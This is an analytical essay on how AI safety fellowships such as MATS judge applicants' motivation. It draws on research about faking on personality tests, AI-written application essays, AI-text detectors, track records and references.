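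### How coaching changes who passes

To illustrate how much damage coaching could do, suppose that 2,000 people apply to a programme and 600 of them (30%) sincerely want to reduce catastrophic risk. If 90% of the sincere applicants and 20% of the others pass a screening question, then 540 sincere applicants and 280 others get through, so 66% of those who pass are sincere.

If the others then learn how to answer and 80% of them pass, the programme lets through the same 540 sincere people but 1,120 others. The sincere share falls to 540 out of 1,660, or about 33%, which is barely above the 30% that the programme would get by not asking the question at all. In general,

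sincere share = s × a / [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

where s is the sincere share of all applicants, a is the pass rate for sincere applicants and b is the pass rate for the others. The question helps only while a is larger than b. The table shows what happens as b rises, with s at 30% and a at 90%. The last column assumes that the programme fills 120 places at random from those who pass.

| Others who pass | Number of others who pass | Sincere share of those who pass | Sincere people among 120 fellows |
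|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 280 | 66% | 79 |
| 40% | 560 | 49% | 59 |
| 60% | 840 | 39% | 47 |
| 80% | 1,120 | 33% | 39 |
| 90% | 1,260 | 30% | 36 |

The first increases in other candidates' pass rate do the most damage. The programme loses 20 sincere fellows when that rate rises from 20% to 40%, but only eight more when it rises from 60% to 80%. A modest amount of coaching is therefore enough to spoil a question that worked well. The programme would notice only a higher pass rate, which it might attribute to better applicants.

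Published guidance also helps sincere applicants, which the example leaves out. Some of the people whose plans BlueDot found vague probably cared about AI safety but didn't know how to describe a plan. Suppose that without guidance, only 60% of sincere applicants pass, along with 10% of the others. Then 360 of the 500 people who pass are sincere, or 72%. If guidance raises the pass rates to 90% and 40%, 180 more sincere people pass, but their share falls to 49%. The second result may well be better for an online course that can teach everyone who passes. A fellowship with 120 places would go from 86 sincere fellows to 59, so it has more reason to limit what it publishes about how it marks applications.

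### Programmes that attract people who want to fool them

The example also assumes that coaching doesn't affect who applies. Habryka argued, in reply to Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, that the people a programme most needs to keep out will adapt to its selection process, and that some will apply because of what it offers. Kidd had written that if outreach brought many weak candidates into AI safety, funders and advanced programmes such as ARENA and MATS could keep their standards high.

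Habryka replied that this wouldn't work, because the people left out think they deserve some of the field's resources and will act as adversaries. He said they make almost every way of judging talent less reliable, and in the worst case organise to weaken the field's judgement so that they can get in. He compared this with the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. He also told Kidd that MATS was the central target of such efforts, and so was badly placed to notice that its measures had stopped working.

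The economics behind this comes from George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which sellers know which cars are defective ("lemons") and buyers don't. Suppose that a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a lemon $4,000, and that owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000. Buyers who can't tell the cars apart will pay the average value. If one car in ten is a lemon, they'll pay $9,400 and good cars sell. Once more than a third are lemons, the average falls below $8,000 and owners of good cars stop selling, so only lemons are left even if most of the cars were good.

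Habryka's *Paranoia* (2025) starts with this model and then considers the obvious remedy of paying for an inspection. He imagines a salesman who also runs the inspection business, and another business that certifies the inspectors. He admits that nobody has a good general solution to clever people who predict how you'll check them and show you what you want to see. People commonly respond by ignoring the suspect information, removing anyone they distrust, or becoming unpredictable. He argues that all three responses can be sensible, though they often look insane to outsiders.

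In a training programme, the inspectors are the people and institutions it relies on to vouch for applicants, and the price is roughly what a place is worth to a committed person. If employers found that many alumni cared only about their careers, they would take the credential less seriously, and committed people would gain less by attending. Committed people might also stop applying because each extra check makes applying more work. The contributor who had recruited for MIRI also worried that the people who are quickest to persuade may be the most easily confused about strategy. A recruiter who measures success by the number of people persuaded would then tend to select poor candidates.

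The comparison is imperfect, because a programme doesn't lower its stipend when it suspects its applicants, but insincere applicants can still flood it. If 2,000 more people apply to the programme in the worked example, all for the money or the credential, only 15% of applicants are sincere. Although the question would be exactly as good as before, only 44% of those who passed the uncoached version would be sincere, instead of 66%, and only 17% of those who passed the coached version.

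Habryka warns leaders who remove people in bulk not to go so far that only the competent schemers are left. Admissions could go wrong in the same way if a programme responded to coaching by demanding more polished answers, because it might reject sincere people who write awkwardly. If 70% of sincere applicants and 80% of the others passed, with no extra applicants, sincere people would make up 27% of those who passed, compared with about 30% if the programme had chosen at random.

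Kidd answered that he might be naive, but he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards, even though MATS had raised its bar in every programme for four years. He acknowledged that the pressure might come later, or might affect the field as a whole more than any one programme. He thought that what had happened to elite universities was undesirable but wouldn't ruin a field, and that AI safety was far from that point. He would also bet that MATS participants had a much larger average research impact than participants in SPAR, a remote part-time programme that had just accepted about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. Habryka replied that he had never claimed MATS's selection was worse than useless.

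Kidd would know if rejected applicants had lobbied for lower standards, so his experience is good evidence on that part of the argument. He would be much less likely to know about people who faked their way in, because successful faking goes unnoticed. His estimate that only about 2% of alumni do capabilities work at frontier companies is more relevant here because it concerns what people did afterwards. It suggests that few MATS fellows wanted that kind of job, but it doesn't show how many took a safety job only for the salary.

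Another person who works on building up the field accepted Habryka's description but not his conclusion. This commenter thought AI safety might have to grow enormously, and would then have to accept a "trust penalty" by letting in some schemers. Investment banks, consulting firms and trading firms choose among crowds of ambitious applicants who tailor their answers, and seem to do fine. The commenter acknowledged that the comparison is weak because AI safety gets poor feedback. A trading firm finds out fairly soon whether a new trader makes money and doesn't need its traders to care about anything else, whereas an AI safety programme may wait years to learn whether a former fellow was serious.

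### What employers have learnt about faking

Nobody seems to have measured how often applicants to AI safety programmes fake their motivation, but psychologists have studied faking in hiring for decades. Most of this research concerns personality questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements such as "I finish what I start" describe them. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) cites dozens of studies showing that people can fake these tests and do so when something important depends on the result.

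*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. On average, applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only slightly higher on openness (0.13) and extraversion (0.11). The average applicant therefore appeared more conscientious than about two thirds of non-applicants.

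The pattern changed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate whatever the job seems to need. This is a problem for AI safety programmes because concern about AI risk is the trait they most visibly want. Asking applicants to explain a theory of change may help, since they must learn something to do it, whereas they can tick a box on a questionnaire without learning anything. This helps less if a language model can write the explanation.

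Real applicants and other people may differ for reasons besides faking, so a stronger design tests the same people twice. Hu and Connelly (2021) combined studies of this kind in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*. Their main finding, according to a summary on the admissions-testing site ITB Academic Tests (*Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?*, 2026), was that applicants do fake when the result can affect selection, but that the effects are moderate. In *Do applicants fake?*, researchers asked people who had applied for a job to retake the same test honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a change the researchers counted. Melchers, Roulin and Buehl (2020) concluded in *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* that most applicants also fake in interviews, at least to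 some degree.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, which studied 5,266 applicants who were turned down for a job and reapplied six months later. They took the same personality test both times, and no more than 5.2% improved their score on any scale. Scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Hogan Assessments' *How Faking Impacts Personality Assessment Results* uses the study to argue that people can't or don't fake such tests, and that faking therefore doesn't matter. The company publishes the questionnaire used in the study, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

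The study is evidence against the idea that rejected applicants learn to do better, at least on a personality test. It is much weaker evidence that people don't fake, because the applicants wanted the job both times. Anyone who exaggerated the first time had the same reason to exaggerate again, so their two scores would match. Studies that also test the same people when nothing is at stake can detect this, and they do find faking. It's also harder to learn from a failed personality test than from a failed application to BlueDot, because BlueDot published its reasons for rejecting people.

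If all applicants exaggerated equally, their order wouldn't change and faking would do no harm. The trouble is that some do it and others don't. Suppose that 40% of 2,200 applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation and the rest answer honestly, and that the two groups are equally suitable. The average score rises by 0.4, close to what Birkeland and colleagues found for conscientiousness. With normally distributed scores, the people a programme keeps would include these shares of fakers:

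| How the programme uses the score | Fakers among those it keeps |
|---|---|
| Rejects the lowest fifth | 47% |
| Rejects the lowest half | 58% |
| Takes only the top 120 | 85% |

Fakers are 40% of the applicants in every row, and rejecting only the lowest fifth barely changes that share. But about 102 of the top 120 applicants are fakers. A score that works tolerably as a low cutoff can therefore rank people very badly, and the problem grows as a programme becomes more competitive.

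### How far faking damages prediction

Researchers disagree about how much worse a test predicts when people have a reason to fake it. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared the validity of personality tests taken by employees with little at stake and by applicants trying to get a job. In matched studies, validity was 0.27 at low stakes and 0.12 at high stakes. Under the earlier formula, with 120 places and 2,200 applicants, that drop would reduce the gain from selecting on the score from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.24.

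The same researchers found a much smaller difference, 0.17 against 0.13, when they compared unmatched studies. These include far more data from applicants (215 samples), but the tests, jobs and measures of success may all differ between the two groups. For *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues gathered 80 pairs of samples, each with one group answering honestly and one with a reason to fake. The average difference in validity was at least 0.05 for each of the five main personality traits. A difference of 0.05 would be a third of 0.15, the validity that Arthur and colleagues estimated for a person's fit with an organisation as a predictor of job performance.

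Some studies find no loss of validity from faking. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compared existing staff with applicants at two large financial institutions (samples of 2,942 and 2,880 people), using the same test and the same measure of performance, and found no significant difference in validity. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) reviewed the recent research in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* and concluded that faking does reduce validity but the tests still predict usefully. Given the matched comparisons, this seems right for personality tests, though the loss could be anything from negligible to more than half.

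Faking a personality test well takes some ability. ITB Academic Tests lists the skills involved, such as working out what an assessor expects and being willing to adapt to it. These skills are useful in many jobs, so a faked score could still predict performance even though it no longer measures personality.

An applicant who works out what a reader wants to hear about catastrophic risk may also work out what a supervisor wants from an experiment, and so earn good ratings from a MATS mentor. But a programme that screens for motivation wants to know what people will do when another employer offers more money, and the same adaptability makes them more likely to accept. Faking could therefore ruin a motivation score's correlation with later careers without changing its correlation with mentors' ratings, and the data that programmes have so far would show only the correlation with ratings.

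Loy and colleagues also recommend treating validity results from low-stakes tests as provisional until there are results from real applicants. An AI safety programme would be tempted to test a new motivation question on its current fellows, because they are easy to reach and mentors have already rated them. A question that worked well on them might be nearly useless on applicants.

### Questions without an obvious right answer

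Test designers have tried to make faking harder by removing the obviously good answer. In a forced-choice test, people see two, three or four statements that sound equally desirable and choose the one that describes them best, instead of rating each statement separately. Candidates who can't tell which answer the employer prefers have little reason to lie.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) combined 82 samples with about 106,000 people and concluded that these tests resist faking, though not completely. Faking was weaker among real applicants than in experiments, where researchers typically tell people to fake. It also depended on the test's format. In ipsative versions, a higher score on one trait means lower scores on others. Quasi-ipsative versions, which loosen this link, resisted faking much better. Faking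 raised conscientiousness scores by 0.49 standard deviations on these versions, compared with 1.27 on ipsative ones. Even 0.49 is no better than the 0.45 that Birkeland and colleagues found on mostly ordinary questionnaires, although the two analyses combined different kinds of study and so aren't directly comparable.

Individual experiments have also given conflicting results on whether forced-choice tests resist faking better than ordinary ones. In one that Martínez and Salgado cite, faking raised scores by 0.26 on a forced-choice test and by 0.96 on an ordinary one. In another, faking affected both formats to a similar degree.

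An AI safety programme could try the same approach by asking applicants to choose between "I'd rather finish a dull project that turns out to matter" and "I'd rather understand a problem that nobody else has understood". Unlike a question about whether they care about catastrophic risk, this choice has no obvious right answer, because a good researcher might choose either. Streams like Ngo's might even prefer the second.

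Writing many such pairs about catastrophic risk itself would be difficult, because the statements have to look equally attractive to the applicant. A programme that has announced its mission on its website has already made any statement about that mission look better than the alternative. Pairs that leave out the mission are harder to fake, but they measure general traits such as persistence or curiosity, which people also bring to capabilities work. Dunlop and colleagues found similar trade-offs in many of the methods for preventing faking, which include warnings to applicants, more neutral wording and game-based tests.

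## Motivation answers written with AI tools

An applicant who wanted to fake an interest in catastrophic risk used to have to read about it and write a plausible answer. Now they can skip the reading and have a language model write the answer in a few minutes, and the model can state the standard arguments about AI risk better than most applicants can.

### Why a written answer used to be informative

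A costly signal of a trait is one that is much more expensive to produce for people who lack the trait. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973, and it fits written applications well. Suppose someone who already cares about AI risk needs three hours to write a good answer, because they did the reading long ago, while an indifferent applicant needs 25. If both value their time at $50 an hour, the answer costs the first $150 and the second $1,250. A typical applicant's chance of a place at MATS is worth about $1,070 in stipend, so the indifferent applicant wouldn't bother. If a language model cuts the work to half an hour for both, the answer costs each $25, and selectors can no longer use it to tell them apart.

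Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off jobs. They scored how closely each application for a coding job was tailored to the advert. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting their price by $26, on a site where most bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and applicants who did it were more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models came into wide use, employers valued tailoring much less, and it stopped predicting who would finish.

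Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications gave employers no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They had little other evidence of ability, since workers' reputations and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site when it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories.

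Language models don't always make applicants harder to tell apart. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators judged their expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average because it made the pitches more alike. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, it helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately. In the cover-letter experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models helped weaker applicants most, but mainly with the standard passages that recruiters care little about, so these applicants got no more interviews.

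All of these results concern skill. Questions about motivation are probably more vulnerable to AI tools, because a model can't give an applicant five years of programming experience but can supply the whole content of an answer about why AI is dangerous. Committed applicants who struggle with English also benefit, but they use the model to express ideas they already have.

### AI-written answers at MATS

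MATS ran applicants' written answers for its summer 2026 round through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* counts an answer as flagged if it scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Of the 2,104 applicants whose text Pangram could analyse, 772 (37%) had at least one flagged answer. The flagging rate varied widely between questions.

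| What applicants wrote | Answers analysed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of their ranking of AI risks | 1,977 | 21.8% |
| Writing samples (two) | 378 and 307 | 7.1% and 11.7% |
| Empirical track (two options) | 516 and 1,072 | 38.0% and 33.4% |
| Policy and strategy track (two options) | 116 and 291 | 42.2% and 44.0% |
| Technical governance track (two options) | 111 and 236 | 51.4% and 50.8% |

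The question closest to motivation asked applicants to explain their risk ranking. Streams ranked 9.7% of the 1,546 applicants whose explanations Pangram scored as human (about 150 people) and 5.1% of the 430 whose explanations it flagged as AI-written (about 22 people). If MATS had rejected everyone with a flagged explanation, it would have lost 13% of the applicants streams ranked, compared with about 22% (37 people) if it had rejected 430 applicants at random. The flag therefore gives some indication of which applicants streams ranked, though less than the risk-ranking score does. Its AUC was 0.574 when MATS used each applicant's highest Pangram score on any answer.

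The flagged applicants didn't necessarily care less about AI risk. Streams were choosing people for research projects, and someone who cares a great deal may have used a language model to fill in the form because they were applying to five programmes that month. MATS warns that Pangram makes mistakes and may flag people who write in a second language and use ChatGPT or Grammarly only for editing.

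Reviewers may also have marked applicants down for writing that sounded AI-generated. MATS couldn't tell whether they did, but its figures for 765 late-stage applicants on the empirical track give some reason to suspect it. Pangram's score had almost no correlation with the skills composite (−0.028), yet mentors were slightly less likely to rank applicants with high Pangram scores. Mentors may have disliked AI prose, or they may have noticed a real weakness that the composite missed. The effect was also small enough (an AUC of 0.552, with a confidence interval starting at 0.510) that there may be little to explain. MATS afterwards suggested a more explicit policy on AI use, so some applicants may not have known that using AI could count against them.

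### How often detectors are wrong

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram and three other detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including novels, news stories, reviews and CVs, and on matching passages from four language models. Pangram wrongly flagged as AI almost none of the longer human passages and at most about 1% of the short ones. It missed at most 2% of the AI passages in any category. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, wrongly flagged up to about 2% of human passages, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged more than half of the human passages in five of the six genres.

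If Pangram was that accurate on MATS's forms, few of the flagged answers were written entirely by humans. Pangram analysed about 5,000 answers, so an error rate of 1% would produce about 50 false flags, whereas 772 applicants had a flagged answer. The bigger uncertainty is whether a model wrote the flagged answers or only edited them. Jabarian and Imas point out that a flagged text might be entirely a model's work, or a second-language writer's own draft that a model rephrased, and that detectors can't yet reliably distinguish the two.

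Real applications may also be harder to judge than published prose. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (2026) reports GPTZero's ratings of 6,000 essays sent to an American medical school. GPTZero rated 2.7% of personal statements from 2021–22 as more likely than not to involve AI. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so nearly all of these were probably false alarms. In 2023–24 the figure was 12.3%, although every applicant had certified that the essay was not the product of AI. GPTZero rated essays by applicants who needed a visa as less likely to be human-written, perhaps because these applicants used more AI help or because GPTZero misjudges their English. The researchers advise schools not to use detectors to decide individual cases.

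Detectors used to be much worse for second-language writers. Pangram, which sells the Pangram detector, describes a 2023 Stanford paper in which several detectors unanimously and wrongly flagged one in five essays by non-native writers. In its own test on second-language English, the company reports an error rate of 0.032%. It has an interest in that result, but Jabarian and Imas's independent test makes a low rate believable. Neither test covers people who wrote a draft and asked a model to correct it.

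Applicants can also evade detection. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught text that had been through a "humanizer", a tool for disguising AI writing. But when the research organisation Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author's style from a few samples, the June 2026 version of Pangram missed 10.1% of the passages and GPTZero missed 10.8%. An applicant could do the same with a few of their own old essays. Detectors will therefore mostly catch people who paste in a model's first answer, and the most determined fakers are the most likely to get through.

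### Teaching fellowships in Ghana

For *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) worked with a non-profit organisation in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach for two years in poor rural schools. Its application resembles those of AI safety programmes. Applicants write six short essays, including ones on why they want to be a fellow and how the organisation's core beliefs resonate with them. Staff or former fellows mark each essay from 1 to 5, and applicants who score at least 18 in total go on to a day of interviews, group work and practice teaching.

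The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications from spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, to three procedures. In the first, human assessors decided alone. In the second, assessors saw GPT-4's marks before giving their own. In the third, GPT-4 decided alone. Different assessors ran the interview day and didn't know which procedure had selected each candidate.

The AI-text detector Pangram flagged at least one essay as AI-written in 60% of the applications and every essay in about 32%. At the researchers' cut-off, it flagged no essays from the year before ChatGPT. Essays flagged as AI-written were about 40 words longer than the others and 55% less likely to include specific details such as the applicant's university.

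Human assessors marked the AI-written essays about 10% higher than the others, and GPT-4 marked them 13% higher. Nobody had told the assessors to take AI use into account, but they grew warier as they read more applications, and the advantage of AI-written essays roughly halved. When assessors could see GPT-4's marks, they overruled those marks 16% more often for AI-written essays than for the others.

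Discounting AI-written applications doesn't seem to have improved selection. When GPT-4 decided alone, 93% of applicants qualified for the interview day, though only 48% attended. About 43% of those with wholly AI-written applications received offers, compared with 37% of the rest. With only 60 AI-written applications, that difference could easily be chance. When assessors had GPT-4's help and often overruled it, about 16% and 29% received offers. The assessors seem to have turned away people who would have done well at the interview day. When human assessors decided alone, the offer rates were nearly the same, at 20% and 21%.

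An interview day tests teaching and teamwork, so the experiment can't show whether people who used AI cared less about Ghana's schools or left sooner. But it makes the gap at MATS harder to interpret as a difference in quality, because a similar gap appeared in Ghana only where assessors could overrule GPT-4.

The essays also had an older problem of inconsistent marking. Two human assessors independently marked 101 of the applications and gave the same mark to only 44% of answers. Agreement was lowest, at 36%, on the question about why the applicant wanted to be a fellow. On the question about core beliefs, any applicant who gave an example of how all three beliefs resonated with them earned top marks under the marking guide. A language model can write such an example for any applicant.

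### Medical school essays in Canada

Choi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the threat of AI to undergraduate medical school admissions*, tested more directly whether assessors can recognise real interest in a career. They had 16 students who wanted to study medicine and eight who didn't write 250-word essays on a question from a real medical school application. Half of the aspiring doctors and all eight of the other students could use ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers also produced eight essays with ChatGPT alone. Eight assessors, including doctors and medical students, rated the essays for suitability from 1 to 7 without knowing that AI was involved.

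| Who wrote the essays | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Aspiring doctors without AI | 4.13 |
| Aspiring doctors with AI | 4.63 |
| Students not interested in medicine, with AI | 4.19 |
| ChatGPT alone | 4.94 |

The differences weren't statistically significant, and Choi and colleagues conclude that people with no real interest in medicine can use AI to write essays as good as those of genuine applicants. But each group had only eight essays, so the experiment could have missed quite a large difference. Assessors also barely agreed with one another (a reliability of 0.147, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings might not have separated the groups even if nobody had used AI. No uninterested students wrote without AI, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT closed a gap or none existed. The study is stronger evidence that short essays are a poor measure of motivation than that AI is the cause.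 Current models write far better than ChatGPT 3.5, so a repeat would probably favour the essays written by AI alone even more.

### Rules about AI use

Organisations have tried different rules on using AI in applications. In May 2025, Fortune reported that Anthropic asked job applicants not to use AI for key questions, because it wanted to assess their "genuine interest and motivations". By July it had changed this policy. In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), Anthropic tells candidates to write the first draft themselves and then use Claude to refine it, but bars AI from live interviews unless the company says otherwise. The *Policy on AI Use* of Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a graduate scholarship programme at Stanford University, is stricter. It allows brainstorming with AI and small corrections to spelling and grammar, but not AI drafts or substantial rewriting.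 MATS bans AI writing, monitors applications for it, and may disqualify people who break the ban.

A ban is the easiest rule to understand, but it mostly disadvantages honest applicants. The American medical school's figures suggest that roughly one applicant in ten used AI after promising not to, and the assessors in Ghana gave AI-written essays higher marks. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, evaluators judged second-language writers more accurately when the writers had help from AI, and those who obey a ban lose that help. A programme can reduce this loss by telling applicants that it will ignore clumsy English, and then doing so.

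Rules that allow AI editing are fairer to these writers but much harder to enforce, since detectors can't reliably distinguish an edited draft from a generated one. They also encourage people to go beyond editing. The Markup (2026), a news organisation, let job applicants use AI and asked why they wanted to work there. Candidates it suspected of being fake submitted answers in which the AI use went far beyond help with phrasing.

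A programme that disqualifies people because of a detector's score will sometimes punish innocent applicants, whichever rule it chooses. It could instead treat a flag as a reason to talk to the applicant. A 15-minute call with each of the 430 people whose explanations Pangram flagged would take MATS about 108 hours in total, and far less if it called only those it would otherwise advance.

### Spoken and supervised answers

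Lermen proposes that applicants explain the case for worrying about AI while they have no internet access, which would make AI help much harder to use. Pivotal asks shortlisted candidates for a short video interview. Imperial Business School's *AI in admissions* describes recorded video answers in which applicants may not read from a script or use AI tools. Applicants can still memorise something a model wrote, and Anthropic encourages candidates to practise their interview answers with Claude. Unlike a recorded interview, a live one lets the interviewer ask follow-up questions that a memorised answer doesn't cover.

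These methods take time. Fifteen minutes with each of 2,200 applicants would take 550 hours, compared with 150 hours for the 600 who reach MATS's last stage. The methods also exclude people who can't attend. In Ghana, 247 of the 494 applicants invited to the interview day came, and the researchers attributed this partly to short notice and fixed dates.

Speaking can be harder than writing for applicants working in a second language, because they can't look up words or revise sentences. A fluent speaker may seem keener than a hesitant one who has thought much more about the subject. Assessors have other biases too. In a field experiment on recorded job interviews, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026, *A Brave New World of Hiring*) found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from AI assessments. Giving applicants the questions a day ahead would help slower speakers,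 but it would also let applicants rehearse more.

### Dropping the essay

Choi and colleagues recommend that medical schools move away from essays. This would save applicants time, and nobody would lose a place for refusing to use a language model or be falsely accused of using one.

The Ghana experiment is a reason to hesitate before dropping written questions, because its essays still contained useful information even though many applicants had used AI. About 49% of the 50 applicants GPT-4 scored highest received offers, compared with 32% of the 50 that human assessors scored highest. The marks covered resilience and leadership as well as motivation, so this is better evidence for keeping some written questions than for keeping the one about why people want to join.

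Dropping essays also shifts weight to the rest of the application, as it did when employers on Freelancer.com turned to work histories, and this favours people who already have relevant experience. A physicist who has only recently become worried about AI and lives in a country with no AI safety groups may have nothing on their CV to show that concern. A paragraph in imperfect English might be their only chance to explain it. A programme that wants such people could keep one short question, use it to find candidates worth talking to, and give no marks for how well they write.

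## Judging motivation by past conduct, references and trial work

A language model can write an applicant's reasons for joining a programme, but it can't change the applicant's past conduct. Programmes that distrust written answers can look at what applicants have already done, ask people who have worked with them, or observe them in a work trial before deciding.

### Why some evidence is harder to fake

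What people have already done can still be a costly signal, as written answers used to be. Two hundred hours of independent study take the same time from anyone, but someone who badly wants to understand AI risk gets something out of each hour, while someone who wants a line on their CV gets much less. For each person,

net cost = hours × (value of an hour spent on something else − value of an hour of the study itself)

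People will do the study if they expect to gain more from it than its net cost. The table applies this rule to three invented applicants, first assuming the study improves their prospects by $3,000, then by $10,000.

| Applicant | Value of an hour elsewhere | Value of an hour's study | Net cost of 200 hours | Studies for $3,000? | Studies for $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, with savings | $50 | $45 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
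| Indifferent, with savings | $50 | $10 | $8,000 | No | Yes |
| Committed, supporting a family | $70 | $45 | $5,000 | No | Yes |

At $3,000 only the first applicant studies, so having studied is good evidence of commitment. Not having studied is weak evidence against commitment, because the third applicant cares just as much but can't spare the hours. At $10,000 everyone studies, so the programme learns nothing about their motives from it.

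A past pay cut is more direct evidence of motivation than an unpaid project, because someone who has already left a better-paid job for safety work has made the choice the programme is trying to predict. But some people don't mind living on less, so a pay cut is weak evidence that they have thought hard about which work reduces the risk. Published criticism of a safety organisation can also be evidence of motivation, because it can lose an ambitious person the goodwill of future employers, whereas someone who wants the field to succeed benefits if the criticism is right. The critic risks much less goodwill when the organisation is already unpopular.

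As AI safety has become a good career, more of the benefit has moved to the last column. MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts and research findings to "build a track record and cultivate strong references". This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to learn, but someone who only wanted the job would do the same things.

Completing a long application is a poor signal of motivation. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on MATS without getting an offer: four on the general form, 13 on applications to streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Those hours would be about as much of a burden to an indifferent applicant as to a committed one, since few people enjoy filling in forms. The burden is also smaller for anyone who applies widely, because other fellowships ask similar questions and yeedrag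 mostly reused polished answers from the MATS form.

In the discussion of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, someone suggested a very long application form that only the keenest would finish. Others replied that promising people are often busy and that the keenest would probably have got involved anyway. One organiser who had used long forms to prevent dropouts decided to shorten theirs.

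### What applicants have already done

MATS found that counting an applicant's courses, groups and years of involvement did little to predict whom its streams would want, and suggested asking instead what applicants had built, published or contributed. For example, one applicant might have taken an introductory course, joined a reading group and attended a conference, while another has done none of these but spent four months of evenings trying to reproduce a published safety result, found a mistake and written to the researchers. The first would score three and the second zero, although the second has probably put in several times as many hours.

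Asking applicants about work they have already done gives an interviewer details to check, such as when they did it, who used it and what they put off to do it. But the question rewards skill as well as commitment, because a beginner may care a great deal and have nothing finished to show. It is fairer to ask what applicants did with the time and training they had.

Past conduct predicts similar conduct later. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, application data predicted which fellows later published, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 across four cohorts. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, the reviewers' score for publication record contributed most to the prediction. MATS warns that these figures are probably too high because it derived and tested the predictions on the same small groups of fellows. By the same logic, people who have turned down money or status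 for a cause may be more likely to do so again, but no programme has tested this.

Programmes can also see whether applicants persist. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied in an earlier round and 6.2% of the 1,633 new applicants. MATS attributes most of the gap to the early stages and says it narrows afterwards. Among late-stage applicants on the empirical track, streams still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of new ones, although the two groups had almost the same average skills scores (2.51 and 2.44).

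Something other than the skills score therefore made returning applicants more attractive to mentors. It could be determination, but returning applicants had also had more time to learn about AI safety and had seen the form before. People who had nearly got in the first time were probably the most likely to try again. Reapplying is also becoming easier, since MATS lets recent applicants start from a copy of their earlier form.

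People's track records depend partly on whom they know. In *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, a student says that encouragement and mentorship from senior organisers in a university club were by far the biggest reason they started machine learning research and applied to SPAR and MATS. An equally worried student at a university without such a club would probably have done less.

### References and the advantage of insiders

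A referee who has worked with an applicant for a year has seen things that an application form can't show, such as whether the applicant finishes dull work or admits mistakes. MATS asks for two referees but contacts them only if the applicant reaches the second stage.

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI system to sort referees in the summer 2026 round by where they worked. The table shows how often streams ranked applicants with and without each type of referee. The last column shows how much higher or lower mentors in an earlier cohort, the ninth, rated fellows who had that type of referee, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

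| Referee's workplace | Applicants with such a referee | Ranked, with | Ranked, without | Difference in mentors' later ratings (ninth cohort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | +0.33 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | −0.49 |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% | −0.15 |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 0.00 |
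| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | −0.33 |
| University, other sciences | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% | +0.52 |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | −0.31 |

Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were nearly three times as likely to be ranked by mentors as other applicants. Four fifths of applicants with such a referee were still not ranked. Requiring one would have excluded 140 of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked (74%).

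The signal was weaker among late-stage applicants on the empirical track, where having such a referee had an AUC of 0.568, meaning that the share with one was about 14 percentage points higher among ranked applicants than among unranked ones. When MATS analysed all the types of referee together, this type had the largest separate effect, but it was modest. That analysis covered only the type and number of references, so it can't show how much information a reference adds beyond an applicant's skills.

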